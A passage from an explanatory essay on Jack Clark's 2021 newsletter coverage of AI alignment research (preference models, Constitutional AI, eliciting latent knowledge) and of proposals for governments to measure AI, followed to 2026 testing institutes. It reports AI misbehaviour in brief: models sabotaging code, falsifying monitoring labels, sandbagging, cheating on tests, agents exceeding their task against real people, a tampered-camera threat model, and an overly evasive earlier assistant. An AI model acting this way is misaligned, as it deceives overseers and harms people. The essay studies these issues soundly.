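For example, an accepted answer with seven votes scores 4, and an unaccepted answer with one vote scores 1. The researchers added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism. The preference models trained first on all these data, and then on a small dataset for the specific task.

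The extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones, when there were only 500 pairs for the final task. It helped less with 5,000 pairs. The public data did not have to resemble the task. For example, training with votes on technical questions made models better at judging summaries.

The researchers got better results when they trained the model to label answer A "good" and answer B "bad" separately, rather than to rank A above B, even though this discarded some of the information in the votes. It raised accuracy on the final task by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs. Their explanation was that a detailed ranking from one website may be wrong for the next task, and the model then has to unlearn it. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary order. The more they scrambled the order between the two stages of training, the more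 slowly the model learned in the second.

### From "step zero" to Constitutional AI

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompts to solve alignment. A prompted model may only be imitating an honest-sounding person from its training text, so it may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Their methods would also work for someone who wanted to train a model for censorship or misinformation.

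A broader objection is that good behaviour on tests doesn't show what a model would do elsewhere. This applies especially to the 2021 results, because Anthropic's own staff wrote the prompt and most of the main test. The researchers wanted others to try to break their methods, but a model could pass those trials too and still misbehave in situations nobody had thought to test.

In Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) called the first paper "step zero". They started with the context-distilled model and had crowdworkers choose between pairs of its replies. In one task the crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better reply, and in the other they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. The team trained preference models first on public votes, as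 in the earlier paper, and then on these choices. They used the preference models' scores as rewards, which made high-scoring replies more likely.

The preference model chose the better reply on 86% of the 2021 test, while people averaged 75%. But in one of its worst errors, it rated a fluent account of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues concluded that people stop penalising a model's mistakes once they are subtle enough. They also worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface".

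Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements about harm with a model's. First, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The team fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produces pairs of replies, and another model judges which reply better fits a principle. The team trains the preference model on these judgements and on human judgements about helpfulness. The researchers used only 16 principles for this stage and chose them rather casually.

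Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than the earlier one at the same level of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive, whereas the earlier one often refused to discuss difficult subjects. Too much training made it preachy, and it would tell people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Anthropic kept preference modelling from its first paper but later dropped context distillation, because reinforcement learning made a much bigger difference. By then, models were scoring well over 90% on the 2021 test, so the team wrote 217 harder questions.

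Its dependence on the judge remains a problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under judges of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. The hope is that the deployed model will behave as an ideal judge would want, even though it was never trained under one. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a way to test a related question, whether training can stop a scheming model from deliberately doing poor work on tasks that are hard to grade.

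Later evidence also supports the objection about tests. In July 2026, the same blog presented four case studies in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. The case studies show that such behaviour still occurs in models that have presumably had far more safety training than the 2021 assistant, though they don't show how common it is.

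### Security, and fixing models afterwards

In October, Clark covered *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. He listed three groups of problems: robustness, or coping with rare events and with inputs designed to fool a system; monitoring, which includes spotting anomalies and hidden backdoors; and alignment, including the tendency of systems to exploit a flawed measure of success. He noted that many of the proposed remedies amounted to more testing, and that such problems had become more urgent now that companies were putting models like GPT-3 on the open internet.

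Clark left out a fourth group, systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to improve computer security. Three weeks later, he summarised an essay in which Kevin Lacker, a Google engineer, asked for something similar. Lacker thought AI was unlikely to suddenly become superhuman at everything. According to Clark, he expected people to build narrow AI that was "intended to be evil" because there was money in it, so he wanted more work on security. Clark gave no opinion on the essay. His next item described how another Google researcher proposed to build a conscious general AI.

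Lacker's advice about security is good whether or not he was right about general AI. But accidents with general systems are no less likely just because criminals will build harmful systems on purpose. The distinction between narrow and general AI also matters less for misuse than he assumed. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that a general assistant trained only to be helpful became easier to use for harm, so a criminal may not need to build a harmful system.

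In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues argued that developers could often deal with harms better "downstream", after the main training. They had in mind fine-tuning, monitoring, staged releases and guidelines for particular uses. Clark quoted the passage at length but stopped just before the list of benefits.

Anthropic's first paper, published the same month, gave them some support, since a prompt alone had reversed the rise in toxicity with model size. The 2022 work on human feedback is less encouraging, because the models' gender biases after that training still closely matched those of the underlying models. Some researchers now intervene earlier. In July 2026, Anthropic described on its blog a way to confine knowledge with dangerous uses, during the main training, to separate modules that the developer can switch off.

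### Eliciting latent knowledge

The quarter's last and most theoretical safety item was the first report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded that year after leaving OpenAI. The report was about a problem ARC called eliciting latent knowledge, which Clark explained using ARC's example of a tampered camera.

Suppose a company trains a model to predict what its cameras will show, and uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to footage that looks good. One such action might be tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. To predict the false footage, the model may have to represent the tampering internally. That information is the latent knowledge, and the problem is how to get the model to report it.

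The natural approach is to train the model to answer questions about the scene, using cases where people know the truth. Two different strategies would answer all of these questions correctly. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents, and a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer for training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that such training does not favour either strategy. Adding examples of tampering that people can detect would help, but tampering too skilful for them to detect would still be a problem. This is a more extreme form of the difficulty that Bai and colleagues had with subtle mistakes.

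ARC described the core of the problem as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Clark expected no quick solution but thought progress would help people build more reliable systems.

There is still no general solution, though researchers have made progress on easier versions. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and other colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue worked best in every setting. *MechELK* (2026) reports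 finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

The researchers could check the results of all these experiments because they had planted the secret or knew the right answer, whereas ARC's problem is hard because nobody can check the result. ARC is now trying to explain mechanically how neural networks produce their behaviour, and its executive director writes in *returning to arc* that it aims to use these explanations to detect and correct misalignment.

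## Why did Clark want governments to measure AI, and have they done so?

Clark thought AI kept catching governments off guard because they had no regular way of finding out what it could do or where people were using it. He and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this case in an August 2021 paper. Clark (2021) told readers about the paper in one paragraph of *Import AI 265* on 13 September, three weeks before the quarter began, and asked anyone in a government to get in touch because he wanted "to help make this happen". The eleven issues from October to December never set out the argument, though a few items come close to it.

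### The proposal

Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had no similar measurements for AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that the usual substitute, consulting experts, was too slow. Face recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake videos) had spread before governments could examine them properly, although researchers had worked on the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Much of the useful information was already public, since AI researchers tend to post their papers online and test their systems on shared benchmarks.

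By measurement, Whittlestone and Clark meant gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well speech recognition copes with regional accents. Monitoring means doing this repeatedly, so that officials notice changes. They had a long list of things to track, including these:

| What a government wants to know | What it could measure | What it could do with the results |
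|---|---|---|
| Whether products work equally well for everyone | Scores of commercial systems on existing test datasets | Check compliance with regulation, publish rankings |
| Which research is advancing fastest | Papers by topic and country, benchmark scores | Direct research funding |
| Who could build the most capable systems | Shares of talent, data and computing power | Decide whom to regulate |
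| What damage AI is doing | A national record of incidents | Prepare for similar harms |
| Where organisations are using AI | Adoption and spending by sector | Choose which sectors to watch |

Their most detailed example is face recognition. In 2018, Gender Shades tested products from IBM, Microsoft and other companies, and found that they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 NIST, the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant differences between groups. But companies keep retraining their products, so a single audit soon goes out of date. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, using existing datasets so that nobody had to collect more images of faces.

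For security, governments could also follow the open research on person re-identification, the technology that most worried Clark in his surveillance items, and on software that attacks or defends other software. They would learn which universities and companies were behind the progress. If work on attacks suddenly rose, they might spend more on defence.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to choose the questions and keep the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. Universities and companies could do some of the technical work under contract. Doing part of it in-house would give governments staff who understood the technology. They thought the obvious way to fail was to set up a measurement body whose figures nobody in government needed, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects that each served a known user.

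Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information in a footnote. Officials would test what an ordinary customer could buy. This made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it would not have covered an unreleased model such as Megatron-Turing NLG. They hoped that tracking large amounts of computing power would give early warning of such models. A government can estimate the compute from a published paper, as they suggested, but by then the model already exists.

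Whittlestone and Clark expected that if governments did nothing, companies would take advantage and release products that harmed other people. Officials would know less and less relative to companies, and would write hurried, imprecise laws whenever something surprised them. Companies would also fund their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests.

### Related items in the quarter

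The closest thing to the proposal in the quarter's issues is a job advertisement in issue 269. Clark was looking for contractors, at more than $100 an hour, to work on the AI Index, an annual report on AI progress from Stanford University that he helped to run. Some would search the research literature for measures of ethics and alignment that the Index could chart over time, and others would improve a tool for ranking countries. The Index already did some of what Whittlestone and Clark had proposed for governments in their August paper. But they had pointed out that such projects usually lack a government's access to national data, and that some may not last.

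Abhishek Gupta's guest section in the same issue covered a paper by the researcher Charlotte Stix on what new public institutions for AI might do. They could coordinate policy, analyse research, develop practical measures, or investigate whether companies obey the rules. A week earlier, Gupta had noted that nobody had yet developed systems to monitor deployed AI products for ethical violations.

"It's hard to manage what you can't measure", Clark wrote in issue 274. He was writing about SustainBench, a set of 15 tests for AI systems that help track progress towards the United Nations' development goals. The systems use satellite and street-level pictures, among other data, to estimate things like household wealth or to find brick kilns in Bangladesh. His remark also fits the August paper's case for governments measuring AI, though here AI was the measuring tool.

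The same issue covered a Facebook translation model that handled several languages and beat the best two-language models in 11 of 14 directions. Clark thought this kind of progress favoured companies, but he could imagine governments building large shared computing facilities and using them to develop models and offer them to the public. This idea, which he gave only one sentence, was more ambitious than the August paper's proposal that governments understand what companies built.

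### Whittaker on who holds the power

In issue 275, Clark covered *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Meredith Whittaker's essay on industry capture, which described a similar imbalance. Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few large companies controlled, not from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to study modern AI therefore depended on those companies. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military influenced what scholars worked on and punished some who dissented. The companies could now shape what everybody else knew about AI, including its harms.

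Clark agreed, but asked how critics could ever match firms that use data and computing power to make "artefacts that are geopolitically and economically relevant". Another item in the issue described an example of that computing power, a 30-petaflop machine in Microsoft's cloud that now ranked among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world. Clark, a former reporter, remembered covering the first machines to average even a few petaflops, which companies like Cray typically installed at national laboratories. Microsoft had reached the top ten with relatively standard equipment.

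Whittaker did have an answer, so it was a little unfair to suggest otherwise. According to Shah (2025), a blog post with the same title as Whittaker's essay, she advised academics and technology workers to talk openly about the bias that industry money introduces, criticise more freely, and organise to protect each other from any backlash. The AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, has since included worker organising in *A Roadmap for Action*. Clark's issue also reported, under the line "What's the opposite of industry capture?", that the US Federal Trade Commission had hired Whittaker and two of her AI Now colleagues.

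None of this gives critics a supercomputer, however, and Clark was right about that. In December 2021, Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* described DAIR, a new independent institute that the researcher Timnit Gebru had founded after Google fired her. Five foundations gave it $3.7 million. At the $199,000 per server Julien Simon quoted in October, that would have bought 18 servers, about half of what one copy of Megatron-Turing NLG needed. DAIR did not set out to train giant models, but it could hardly have repeated other labs' work to check their results.

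Public computing facilities might help with that. Clark was an outside reviewer of Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a plan for a research cloud funded by the US government. A contributor to The Hill explained that the government would first buy researchers time on existing commercial clouds and build public ones in the long term. Whittaker objected on social media that such schemes mostly pay the big technology companies, which strengthens them. This is a good objection to the first stage, but a weaker one to publicly owned machines. In August 2022, Clark (2022) wrote that no Western government had a secret team building very large general models.

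### The testing institutes

Governments have since built something like the measurement body described in the 2021 paper. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and with attracting skilled staff despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Several, including the American one, use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect, which is the kind of reusable public infrastructure that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

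The institute also repeats its measurements. It found that through most of 2025, the best open models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity tasks. More recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind. A government could use a figure like that to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

Testing models before release goes further than the 2021 proposal, because it needs the privileged access that Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out. The institute has no legal power to demand this access. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Clark's company had for the first time released a model without sending it to the institute. Later that month, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the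 British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It backed down after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't take its access for granted.

An institute that kept to the 2021 plan would avoid this problem, but it would see each model only when customers did. Neither arrangement is satisfactory for a model that might be dangerous as soon as it is released. A legal right to test models before release would be better, though in Britain it would need legislation. The institute itself isn't asking for more power over companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help the industry develop good practice and says it does not seek to impose requirements.

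The American body, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. Whittlestone and Clark had worried that a body could be too remote from policymakers to be useful. This one is too close to them, since the officials it reports to may prefer some results to others and outsiders can't check its findings.

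Testing can also do harm, which the 2021 paper did not discuss. In August 2026, the British institute reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during one of its cybersecurity tests and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests, and reports that the institute could resume most of its work by the start of October.

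### What a score can miss

Whittlestone and Clark relied heavily on benchmarks, but they admitted that a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a system affects people, and that researchers would also need to study how AI systems interact with society. They suggested tracking several measures together. For instance, a government could compare progress on the image collection ImageNet with progress on harder variants, which contain confusing photographs or drawings and sculptures of familiar objects. If scores rise on ImageNet but not on the variants, the technology is probably less reliable than it looks.

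*Measuring and forecasting risks from AI* replies more broadly that measurement doesn't have to mean benchmarks. Researchers can also use datasets to study how models learn. For example, they discovered "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns something, by training networks on artificial data.

The proposal to publish rankings is riskier. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that companies would compete to make the fairest system, for example, much as appliance makers compete on energy ratings. But a company could raise its score without making its product much fairer. Models may also game tests, though government testing can detect this. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the British institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated.

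### Companies' interests and companies' reports

Anthropic had an interest in how governments would regulate AI, and Whittlestone and Clark thanked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for discussions or comments on drafts. Their proposal placed little burden on companies. It required no access to unreleased models, and they hoped it would let governments intervene with "a lighter touch than regulation". But they also wanted governments to help set the standards for assessing AI so that industry could not "mark their own work", which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to propose.

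In the same 2022 thread, Clark wrote that a surprisingly large part of AI policy work at big technology companies consisted of getting governments to look at one area and away from another where the technology was advancing. That is a reason for governments to do their own measuring, but also to be cautious when company staff, including Clark, advise them on what to measure. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to start with the measures that researchers already used, but if Whittaker was right, companies had a great deal of influence over that research.

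Measurement is least independent when companies test their own models and report the results. This can give a government information it could not get elsewhere, but the company decides what to look for. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, contrasts such reporting with direct monitoring of computing power. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop dangerous training if they ever decide to, which would require them to know where the AI chips are and check what people run on them. Governments that rely on company reports or lawsuits need much less of this monitoring but have to accept less assurance.

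Even direct monitoring of compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A government that ranked models by training compute would have put Megatron-Turing NLG above Chinchilla, which did better on most of the tests they shared. Methods also keep improving, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end, it would fall to about one eightieth in four years, so a government would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitoring smaller computers. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier, but Barnett expects the chips to spread unless governments intervene.
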